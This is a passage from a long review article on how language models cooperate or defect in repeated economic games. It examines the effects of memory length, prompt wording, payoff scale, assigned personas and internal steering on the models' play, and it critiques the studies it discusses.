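All five models cooperated more with a long, mostly invented record than with a short, real one, so the length of the prompt can't explain the decline. A long record can support cooperation if the rounds in it went well. The improvement faded as the researchers restored real rounds. With 40 real rounds, Gemma and Llama 4 Scout were back to cooperating only 11 or 12 percent of the time.

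Because the invented rounds showed both players cooperating, a model might have concluded that its partner was trustworthy, or it might have carried on with what looked like its own habit. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by inventing a record in which only the partner had cooperated.

### Pairing long and short memories

In another test, one player saw 80 past rounds and its partner saw two. In the trust game, the player with the short record cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. The gap was widest in Llama 4 Scout, where the player with the short record cooperated in 32 percent of rounds and the player with the long record in 4 percent. However, Player 1 always had the short record, and the two roles have different payoffs, so the role may explain part of the gap.

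The public goods game is the same for all players, so it allows a cleaner comparison. In groups of one player with a short record and two with long ones, gpt-oss 20B contributed in 38 percent of rounds when it had the short record and 5 percent when it had a long one. For Mistral, the rates were 71 and 49 percent. Gemma's rates differed by only 5 percentage points, and the two Llama models' rates were practically the same.

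The researchers describe long-memory players as spreading distrust through the group. That fits gpt-oss 20B, whose groups contributed 47 percent of the time when every member had a short record and 28 percent when one member had a long record. But Llama 4 Scout's contributions rose from 83 to 89 percent with the same change.

### Do models become more suspicious?

*The Memory Curse* attributes the decline in cooperation to weaker forward-looking intent "rather than rising paranoia", yet one of its figures shows a "paranoia ratio" that rises as the record grows. Both come from word counts in about 378,000 passages of the models' written reasoning. The researchers counted defensive words, such as "betray" and "risk", and cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual". The ratio is the defensive words' share of the two groups combined, so it can rise without any increase in defensive words.

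| Model | Defensive words per 1,000, 2 → 80 rounds | Cooperative words per 1,000, 2 → 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.2 → 10.7 | 42.0 → 37.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 → 12.3 | 30.4 → 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.5 → 16.9 | 23.8 → 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 → 9.4 | 16.8 → 10.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 14.4 → 12.9 | 35.6 → 15.3 |

Defensive language hardly changed, while cooperative language became rarer in every model. The figure is therefore consistent with the explanation, but its label is misleading.

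Still, distrust could have changed while the count of defensive words stayed flat, because a model can expect its partner to defect without using fearful language. In round 256 of a trust game, Gemma decided to keep defecting because of "the opponent's unwavering behavior". That phrase expresses a confident prediction of defection but contains no words from the defensive list. The word "trust" is also on the cooperative list, so a fall in cooperative language could reflect falling trust.

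In a second pair of word lists, one contained forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", and the other contained terms about risk and past patterns. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50 percent of the matches in the immune combinations and 34 percent in the others. But players who are already cooperating have more reason to write about mutual benefit, so this difference could be a result of cooperation as well as a cause of it.

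Neglect of the future can't be the whole explanation, because a record of past play also changes models' choices when there is no future to consider. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked trained models for one contribution to a public good in a round declared to be the last. A self-interested player would contribute nothing in that round, regardless of past play. Seeing a record of past play lowered the models' contributions by 12 to 16 points on average, although the effect varied widely between model families. The models seem to be responding to how others have behaved, as many people do, and not only to what they might gain later. The paper also found that the training that turns text predictors into assistants worsens the decline in cooperation.

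### Removing the written reasoning

*The Memory Curse* also repeated the games with instructions to output only a move. For each model, it highlights the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. In the trust game with 80 past rounds visible, for example, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time without written reasoning and 7 percent of the time with it.

The usual effect is smaller than in these worst cases. Averaged over all 28 combinations, extending the record from 2 to 80 rounds lowered cooperation from 77 to 50 percent with written reasoning and from 75 to 60 percent without it. Reasoning therefore made the decline nearly twice as large, but cooperation still fell by 15 points without it. In some cases, reasoning raised cooperation. With 80 visible rounds, Gemma contributed to the public good 53 percent of the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't.

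The two gpt-oss models account for much of the remaining decline. When gpt-oss 120B was told to output only a move, its contributions to the public good still fell from 80 to 9 percent. Both are reasoning models and may have reasoned before answering despite the instruction.

The published results for a three-round record may contain a mistake. Without reasoning, Gemma's contribution rate was 79 percent at that length and zero at every other length. Several other models' three-round results without reasoning also resemble their results with reasoning. The comparison between 2 and 80 rounds doesn't depend on the three-round results.

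### Training a model to look ahead

The researchers tested the forward-looking explanation most directly by training a model to reason in that style. They collected reasoning that six models had written during public goods games and had Llama 3.3 70B score it for attention to the future, coherence and use of the record. After further filtering, they trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 examples.

With 80 visible rounds, the trained model contributed to the public good 99.9 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. Its cooperation also rose in games it had not trained on, from 85 to 100 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma result was less stable than the others, and at some record lengths between an eighth and a quarter of runs ended with the players undercutting each other.

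The researchers chose examples by their style of reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98 percent of the chosen examples ended in a contribution. Mistral may therefore have learned mainly to cooperate. A comparison model trained on equally cooperative examples without the forward-looking reasoning would have helped to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the cooperative examples.

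Mistral's improvement in other games is some evidence that it learned more than a label. But in the published rules, the cooperative option is labeled A0 in the public goods game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game. Only the result in the traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative claim is A3, rules out that Mistral simply learned to answer A0.

The training also raised cooperation when the record was short, from 38 to 92 percent in the trust game with two visible rounds. It therefore seems to have increased cooperation in general rather than specifically countering the effect of long records. The trained copies played only each other and almost never defected in most of the games, so the experiment doesn't show what the trained model would do after a betrayal, or whether a partner who always defected could exploit it.

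### Is lasting retaliation rational?

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation, but retaliating for hundreds of rounds is much harder to justify when play is almost sure to continue.

In *The Memory Curse*'s version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player needs only about 1 percent confidence that the partner will reciprocate to justify opening with cooperation, compared with 0.5 percent under the usual payoffs. In the three-player public goods game, a player needs about 1 percent confidence that both partners will reciprocate, which means about 10 percent confidence in each if they decide independently.

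After a long run of mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could try to make peace by cooperating for two rounds, then go back to defecting if the partner hasn't cooperated by the second. This loses about 200 points against a constant defector, but against tit-for-tat it restores cooperation and gains about 9,800 points over the rest of the game. It is therefore worth trying if the chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat is above about 2 percent.

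A long record could justify such extreme pessimism if the partner had ignored many offers to cooperate, but a record of mutual defection doesn't, because a partner playing tit-for-tat could also have produced it. The reasoning model studied by Tirapongprasert and colleagues increasingly overlooked this possibility.

In the trust game, Llama 4 Scout's long-memory player defected 96 percent of the time, even though its partner cooperated in about a third of rounds. Exploiting this partner would earn roughly 9 points a round in the better-paid role and less than 5 in the other, while steady mutual cooperation would earn 10 in either. If the partner would have responded to more cooperation, the long-memory player was losing points by defecting. Permanent retaliation can still be part of an equilibrium, but to justify continued defection, a player would need to be almost certain that the other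 would never forgive.

### Longer records and human players

People can also cooperate less when they see more of the past. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students in Beijing played at least 150 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs in the same proportions as in *The Memory Curse*. In each round, each student played a randomly chosen member of their group of eight. Partners were anonymous, so students had to rely on an on-screen record, which showed between zero and four of the pair's previous meetings.

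Over the second half of the game, cooperation was highest, at about 60 percent, among students who saw two past meetings, and significantly lower among those who saw four. Among students who saw none, it fell to about 10 percent by the end. In many of the models, cooperation also rose and then fell as the history got longer, but over a much wider range of history lengths. *The Memory Curse* describes the students as overwhelmed by the noise in a long history, although four meetings is a short one.

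Ma and colleagues found that a longer record of play had opposing effects on students. Students were less likely to break off cooperation when a longer record showed both players cooperating throughout. But they gave past defections more weight than past cooperation, and those who saw two or more past meetings were less likely to resume cooperating after mutual defection than those who saw only one. Similarly, in the models' trust games, long records increased cooperation when they contained no defections and reduced it when they did. The human results don't show whether cooperation would keep falling with 80 visible rounds.

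### When the record is false

A bad record can also mislead players about what others tried to do. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested this in stag hunts with seven models. In the main version, five copies of a model announced their moves in turn, and the hunt succeeded if at least three chose stag. Players who chose stag got 4 points if the hunt succeeded and nothing if it failed, while those who chose hare got 2 either way. The software secretly reversed some players' moves and gave each reversed move an invented justification.

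Hunts succeeded 97 percent of the time when the software reversed one player's moves, but only 12 percent of the time when it reversed four players' moves. The reversals themselves caused most of this drop, since even if all five players chose stag, only one of those choices would count as stag. Judged by the players' original choices, 78 percent of hunts would still have succeeded.

The remaining decline suggests how distrust could begin to spread. Players whose moves the software left alone were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports they had seen were of stag than if none were. A rational player who took the reports at face value would behave in broadly the same way. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice if each of the other players is at least about 39 percent likely to choose it. A false report of hare can push a player's estimate of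 that likelihood below the threshold, and if the player then chooses hare, the next player has another reason to do the same.

But these games lasted only one to four rounds, and the five-player version had no comparison groups that received honest reports throughout. The prompt also told models to help the group coordinate and to consider whether they trusted the others. The experiment shows that models respond to false evidence of defection, but it was too short to show whether they would stay distrustful once the reports became accurate again.

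## How much depends on the wording of the game?

People cooperate more or less depending on a game's name. Liberman, Samuels and Ross showed this in 2004 with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that they called the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others. Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024) reports that people were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name and that most of them ended with fewer points. The players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

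*Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2024) reviews two decades of similar results. For example, people turn down low offers in an ultimatum game more often when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Capraro argues that words evoke emotions and suggest norms, which shape the choice. Words may also change what players expect of each other. Someone who hears "Wall Street" may prepare for a ruthless partner, but Capraro notes little research on this. The name could therefore make people more distrustful, or just more willing to compete.

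Language models respond to such changes too. In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels had models play differently framed dilemmas with each other. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, describe the resulting framing effects as strong and similar in kind to those in people.

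### Removing the name, then the labels

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed the wording of the dilemma one piece at a time. They tested two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, with 8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Two copies of the same model played each other for 50 rounds, answering with a single word each time.

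The first prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma, labeled the moves Cooperate and Defect, and stated that the Nash equilibrium was for both players to defect. The researchers then removed that statement, removed the game's name, doubled every payoff and added one, and finally relabeled the moves Circle and Square. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

| Version of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
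|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Llama-3-8B almost always defected in the named game but cooperated about half the time when it saw the same payoffs without the name. Its results varied widely between runs because it chose its answers partly at random. When the researchers made it always give its most likely answer, its cooperation rate rose from 2 to 100 percent. Removing the name gives a distrustful player little reason to trust its partner, so the defections look like a learned response to a famous game.

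The model's play in a stag hunt is also evidence against general distrust. Players earned 4 points each if both hunted stag and nothing for hunting it alone, while choosing hare always earned 3. Hunting stag therefore made sense only for a player at least 75 percent sure that its partner would do the same. When set to always give its most likely answer, Llama-3-8B hunted stag in all 50 rounds, including the first. But the prompt named this game too, so the model may again have been repeating a familiar answer.

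The three larger models kept cooperating until the labels changed. Steady cooperation could be one equilibrium of this game, because the prompt described "many rounds" without saying when they would end, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the models' full cooperation a failure to play the equilibrium. The prompt also told the models to maximize their own payoff, and each cooperating player earned 150 points, compared with 50 for constant mutual defection.

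These models also did not cooperate unconditionally. When the researchers paired different models in the named game, any two of the larger ones cooperated throughout. But in every pair that included Llama-3-8B, both models defected almost constantly, and the larger one cooperated in only about three of the 50 rounds. The paper calls this contagion, though a larger model playing tit-for-tat would produce the same result.

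The wording of the request to reason also mattered. Two copies of Llama-3-70B almost always defected when told to think step by step. When told they could reason privately before deciding, they cooperated in about half of the rounds on average, with large differences between runs.

### Swapping what the labels mean

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) kept the words "cooperate" and "defect" but swapped their consequences, so that "cooperate" became the selfish option. Two players who both "defect" serve one year in prison each, and two who both "cooperate" serve three. If one player "cooperates" and the other "defects", the one who "cooperates" goes free and the other serves five years.

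When the prompt named the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo chose "cooperate" in every opening move under both sets of payoffs. With the swapped payoffs, the move labeled "cooperate" was actually defection, but their written reasoning still recommended tit-for-tat because it starts by cooperating.

Ong then called the options X and Y and replaced years in prison with dollars lost. With this wording, both models mostly followed the payoffs. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it opened with the mutually beneficial option 95 percent of the time under the original payoffs and every time under the swapped ones. Without reasoning, it did so 75 and 70 percent of the time. Mistral-Nemo's rates ranged from 75 to 100 percent. The prompt always listed the mutually beneficial outcome first, which may have raised these rates.

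These two models stayed cooperative without the word "cooperate", even though the prompt called the game a competition. When Pal and colleagues labeled the moves L and R, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 still opened with cooperation every time. The larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested seem to depend on the word much more.

### Games with no familiar name

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and labeled the moves Circle and Square. Six had the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three larger models, which had always cooperated in the named dilemma, cooperated no more than 39 percent of the time in any of the six, and Qwen2.5-72B did so at most 1 percent of the time. The paper concludes that no model settled into constant cooperation in any of these dilemmas, though Llama-3-8B cooperated 95 percent of the time in one of them and almost never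 in four others.

The researchers altered the payoffs along with the labels, so the new payoffs could account for some of the change. Even so, in all six dilemmas the threat of permanent defection could have sustained cooperation if the chance of another round was above about 86 percent. Cooperating was therefore still reasonable in a long game.

With the familiar words removed, the models' mix of moves was still usually not close to a single-round equilibrium. Qwen2.5-72B came close in 42 percent of the 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17 percent, Llama-3-8B in 8 percent and Llama-3-70B in none.

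### What happens inside the models

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers, each of which revises a list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next word. A method called the logit lens applies this conversion after every layer to estimate what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the method to dilemma prompts with an invented history of 5 to 24 rounds of mutual defection. Through the first 24 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, the readings favored defecting. The probability of cooperating then rose sharply, reaching 95 percent at the second-to-last layer, and fell to 39 percent at the last. It also rose sharply in the base version of the model, which has had no instruction training.

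The surge appeared whenever the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, whether or not the game was named. When the moves were called Circle and Square, the surge disappeared and the model strongly favored whichever move the history repeated.

In the two largest models, the probability also surged late and then fell by a smaller amount. The paper argues that the remaining probability ranks the three models in the same order as their cooperation after written reasoning, but its own results contradict this.

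| Model | Peak probability of cooperating | After the last layer | One-word answers | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 39% | Defects | Defects |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 82% | Cooperates | Defects |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 59% | Cooperates | Mostly defects |

The paper reports that Llama-3-70B's play after reasoning was at a distance of 0.00 from the equilibrium, on a scale where 2 means full cooperation, so both copies must have defected in practically every round. Yet the paper gets the order to match by describing this play as fully cooperative. Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperating but was one of the least cooperative models after reasoning. The readings fit the one-word answers better than the play after reasoning, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

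They also fail to explain Llama-3-8B's change when the name disappeared. Its final probability of cooperating stayed between 36 and 39 percent in all four versions with the original labels, while its actual cooperation rate ranged from 2 to 100 percent. This may be partly because the prompts for the internal tests lacked the chat formatting used during play. The researchers also took the readings before the model had written any reasoning.

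The researchers have stronger evidence that they can control Llama-3-8B's choice. They identified one direction in its internal activity, a pattern of numbers whose strength can vary. As they raised that strength at a single layer from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 percent, and the model still wrote fluently. Three random directions had only erratic effects.

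What the direction represents is less clear. When the researchers repeated their search with new prompts, they found a direction unrelated to the first. Setting this new direction to the same positive strength never raised the probability of cooperating above 51 percent.

In the stag hunt, strengthening the first direction also made the model more likely to choose hare, the safe option, although greater trust should make a player more willing to hunt stag. The direction may instead push the model away from the move that both players have been repeating, which was defection in the dilemma prompts. The evidence therefore does not establish that the direction represents trust, or even cooperation in general.

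### Payoff size and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't change a rational player's choice, because the trade-offs between the outcomes stay the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this in ten-round dilemmas between copies of the same model. The original penalties were 2 each if both players cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector's penalty was 0 and the cooperator's was 10. They multiplied these penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and collected 200,000 decisions in five languages.

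| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary whole numbers. Whether an experimenter would call it hostile or friendly therefore depends on which scale they used. The largest changes generally came at the small end of the range, which fits the results of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, whose larger models barely responded when one set of whole numbers replaced another. Averaging the five models hides much of the effect, because some cooperated more as the payoffs grew and others less.

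Every prompt also described the player as either cooperative or selfish, so these rates don't measure a default stance. At the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish, possibly because they misread the decimal penalties. Han and colleagues did not test whether the size of the numbers or their format caused the change.

The most cooperative language differed from model to model. In four of the five models, payoff size had its largest effect when the prompt was in English. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed the outcomes as penalties but told the model to maximize its reward. A model that took this literally might have aimed for the longest prison sentence, so the differences between languages may come partly from this flaw.

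### Moral stories and talk of risk

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) compared neutral versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game with versions that had a moral story. In one story, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival companies choose whether to violate their users' privacy, and in the third, they choose whether to sell an environmentally harmful cleaner. The models had no stated goal, and their partners either always cooperated or always defected. In the public goods game, the cooperation rate is the share of its money that the model contributed.

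| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% |

Every model cooperated more in the moral versions. A moral story, unlike a new label, can give a reasonable player a new reason to cooperate. Someone who cares about keeping promises or protecting customers should treat a signed contract differently from a choice between two letters, even if the points are the same. The increase therefore doesn't show that the models misunderstood the game or trusted their partners more.

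Most models cooperated most in the contract story, where a false report would harm only the partner, and least in the privacy story, where the victims would be users outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players could explain this, since the contract story describes partners and the others describe competitors. A model might expect a partner to be more honest than a competitor, but the study did not measure what the models expected.

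*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard description of the dilemma with a moral one and one about risk. The moral version described the moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. The risk version described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier, although defecting earns at least 1 point and cooperating can earn zero. A cautious model would cooperate if it relied on this description, but defect if it compared the worst payoffs itself.

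In games between two copies of GPT-5.2, cooperation differed by up to 19 percentage points between these descriptions. An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found most consistently that the moral description increased cooperation.

### Formatting and pre-filled answers

Changes that seem cosmetic can have larger effects. Ye and colleagues gave each model the same character, a strategic player who tries to maximize its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. They wrote the description as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Separately, they varied how the prompt displayed past rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between copies of the same model across any two versions, in percentage points.

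| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Description of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Display of past rounds | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 percent of the time with the prose description and 23 percent with the bulleted one. The wording also differed slightly. The prose included an instruction to gain an advantage "while staying competitive", and the list gave "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, which may have added emphasis. In the bottom row, only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant, and Gemini's 9-point difference between game descriptions was not.

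Changing the prompt from prose to bullets shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against simple programs, compared with 75 against its own copy. When both players have the same prompt, wording that makes each a little more likely to defect can start a series of retaliations. A cooperation rate from games between copies therefore reflects both the model's response to the prompt and its response to a partner reading the same prompt.

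Some rewordings matter less. When Backmann and colleagues rewrote two of their prompts in three ways each and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation changed by an average of only 1.8 points. The test was small and used partners whose moves were fixed, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated so rarely across the whole study that its cooperation often could not fall much further. Still, the result is evidence that models can give stable answers when a paraphrase keeps the same story and numbers.

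A suggested answer can also influence a model. Montero-Porras and colleagues had seven models take up to 30 tokens each from a shared resource. Taking about 11 was best for the group, and the equilibrium was about 18. Some prompts came with a number already filled in, such as 26, which matches neither benchmark.

GPT-5.4 chose 26 with 27 percent probability when the prompt described it as a "pre-selected" number that the model could change. The probability rose to 88 percent when the prompt described it as a "pre-filled" number that the model could keep or replace. The same change raised Qwen3.5-9B's probability from 27 to 90 percent, while an instruction to "select whatever number you prefer" reduced it to zero.

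The researchers also used a game in which four players had to contribute a total of at least 60 tokens or lose whatever they had put in. Contributing a fair share of 15 makes sense only if the others are likely to contribute enough too, so a contribution of zero could look like distrust. But most of the models were more likely to contribute a given number when it was already filled in on the form, whether it was 0, 15 or 30. An experimenter could therefore mistake a model that leaves the form unchanged for one that expects its partners to contribute too little. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly responded to the prefilled number in this game, even though both often followed it in the other one.

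### What a single cooperation rate can show

Whether GPT-4o appears cooperative depends on the experiment. It opened with cooperation every time in Ong's named game, and did the same for Pal and colleagues unless they told it to maximize its own points. Backmann and colleagues measured its cooperation rate at 20 percent in their neutral games and 68 percent in their moral ones. These studies also differ in their payoffs, partners and length, so wording doesn't explain the whole range.

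In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims*, Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. To support a claim about a model's default stance, researchers should test the model with neutral labels in random order, several payoff sizes and more than one description of the game, without suggesting an answer. These tests would produce a range of cooperation rates, and if the range is wide, as it is for Grok 4.20, no single rate describes the model's character.

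Some models can sometimes remain more cooperative than others even when changes to the game alter their cooperation rates. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's lowest cooperation rate at any payoff size was slightly higher than the highest rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano or Qwen3. In the experiment by Backmann and colleagues, the four least cooperative models in the neutral games were also the four least cooperative in the moral ones, in the same order.

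Even a defection rate that stayed the same across wordings would not show what a model expects of its partner. If renaming a stag hunt makes a model defect but the model still predicts the same move from its partner, falling trust is unlikely to be the reason. If the model also predicts that its partner is less likely to cooperate, it may have taken the name as evidence about the partner, as people perhaps do with "Wall Street".

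## Do persona and the partner's identity change the stance?

A persona and the partner's identity can both change a model's stance a great deal. GPT-4o and GPT-5 stopped cooperating altogether when a prompt gave them a very disagreeable personality. Several models also switched from defecting to cooperating when the prompt described their partner as similar enough to them. These effects vary widely between models and don't explain why a model with no persona plays as it does.

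### Characters assigned by prompt

In early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, reported in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) assigned the model altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish personas. Its choices matched these personas to some extent, more clearly in a dictator game than in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They also describe an earlier experiment by Horton, in which sentences such as "You only care about your own payoff" changed the choices of newer versions of GPT-3 but not older ones.

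Later models follow such descriptions much more closely. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each model first filled in a personality questionnaire, then played ten-round dilemmas with the usual payoffs against five simple programs. During the games, the prompt listed the model's scores with one trait changed to 1 or 5, the ends of the scale.

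With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any of the programs. With agreeableness set to 5, both cooperated more, even with a program that always defected, though GPT-5 was harder to exploit. The other four traits made little difference to either model.

Agreeableness covers empathy, cooperativeness and tolerance, so telling a model it has almost no agreeableness is close to telling it to defect. Neuroticism is a better test of caution because it covers emotional instability and sensitivity to stress. Yet GPT-4o and GPT-5 played about the same whether their neuroticism score was 1 or 5. A nervous character apparently did not make them more guarded, although Sakai and colleagues did not ask the models what they expected of their partners.

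Backstories seem to have a weaker effect than trait scores. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters, including a student whose colleague had stolen her credit and a cynic who thinks people are nice only when they want something. Four small open-weight models played each character in Portuguese over 15 rounds, with the usual payoffs and a short conversation before each choice. Their partner was GPT-4.1 Mini with no assigned character.

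Both players cooperated in about 74 percent of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 percent. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently. Self-interested characters, and two that the researchers classed as analytical, exploited their partner most. Two of the four models, Phi-4 and Ministral 3B, cooperated throughout most of their games, whichever character they played. But the models never played without a character, so the experiment can't show how far the personas moved them from their defaults.

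A persona can have the opposite of its intended effect, as it did at the smallest payoffs in the experiment by Han and colleagues. *More at Stake* (2026), which covers the same experiment, reports that the Claude and Gemini models followed their personas once the payoffs were larger. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked models with different dispositions to write complete strategies for the repeated dilemma, and found that the format of the prompt also affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better.

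### Shifting a trait inside the model

Researchers can also change a trait without describing it in the prompt. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*. They used contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to each Big Five trait, then strengthened or weakened it while the model played ten-round dilemmas. The table shows the median rates for the unaltered model and the model with strengthened agreeableness.

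| Behavior | Unaltered | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after a constant defector defects | 0% | 44% |
| Cooperates after a random partner returns to cooperation | 0% | 75% |
| Defects after a random partner defects | 100% | 25% |
| Announces one move and makes the other (altruistic partner) | 70% | 0% |

The unaltered model typically kept defecting after its partner had returned to cooperation. This looks like a grudge, but it is also the best response to a partner who chooses at random.

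Two agreeable copies playing each other served 60 percent fewer combined years in prison than two unaltered copies. That is close to the largest reduction possible with these payoffs, which is 67 percent, for a change from constant mutual defection to constant mutual cooperation.

The altered model had probably not become more trusting. Greater trust could explain a cooperative opening, but a player who updates its beliefs would soon stop expecting cooperation from a partner that defects every time. The altered model still cooperated with such a partner 44 percent of the time. It may have given more weight to its partner's prison sentence, or it may have become more likely to choose whichever move the prompt labeled "cooperate".

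### Is the default itself a persona?

These experiments don't establish that a model with no assigned character is just playing another one, perhaps that of a helpful assistant. A model that can play a selfish character convincingly may still have a disposition of its own, generous or selfish, when no character is assigned.

Sakai and colleagues found that models played differently when the prompt included their own scores from a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o became more cooperative toward random players and constant defectors. GPT-5, which had often defected in the last round, cooperated almost all the time with the three programs that start by cooperating, and earned less as a result. These results count against a simple version of the idea that a model's ordinary play comes from the personality the questionnaire measured, because adding the scores should then change nothing.

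The questionnaire also didn't predict the differences in how the models played. Their average agreeableness scores were almost the same (4.15 for GPT-3.5, 4.31 for GPT-4o and 4.24 for GPT-5), but GPT-3.5 cooperated much more than the other two with partners that always defected, and GPT-5 stood out for defecting in the last round. All three scored well above the human average of 3.66, perhaps because models tend to give socially desirable answers. A persona could still explain how they played even if the questionnaire didn't detect it.

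Ong and colleagues strengthened a pattern in a model's internal activity, which shows that the pattern can affect behavior but not that it normally does. Better evidence would come from measuring how active the agreeableness pattern is in each game when the prompt assigns no character, and checking whether this predicts how often the model cooperates. Researchers could then remove the pattern. If the model's usual cooperation or defection disappeared while it still understood the payoffs, the trait would be part of the cause.

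A persona should also affect play consistently across games. A selfish character would keep more in a dictator game. A distrustful but generous one would share as much as usual in that game, but would avoid hunting the stag in a stag hunt and predict low returns in a trust game.

### Telling a model that it is playing itself

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute, and each contributed point gave each player 0.8 points. The prompt described the partner as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. It also told the models to prioritize collective welfare, told them to maximize their own payoff, or gave neither instruction.

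The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt gave the partner the model's own name, in games where both players had the same instruction. Each cell gives the figure from the original experiment, followed by the figure from a repeat in which the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped reminding the models each round whom they were playing, and stopped asking for their reasoning.

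| Model | Collective welfare | No goal | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 / −0.5 | +0.5 / +0.3 | +3.0 / +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 / −0.3 | +0.5 / +0.2 | +3.3 / +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 / +0.4 | +0.2 / −0.2 | +2.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 / −0.1 | +0.1 / −0.4 | +2.6 / −0.6 |

In the middle column, which is the closest to a default stance, the partner's name changed contributions by half a point or less. In the original experiment, the name made selfish players contribute more and public-spirited players contribute less. Most of this effect disappeared in the repeat, so the reminders or the request for reasoning may have caused it. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the reminders, and in one game it counted seven.

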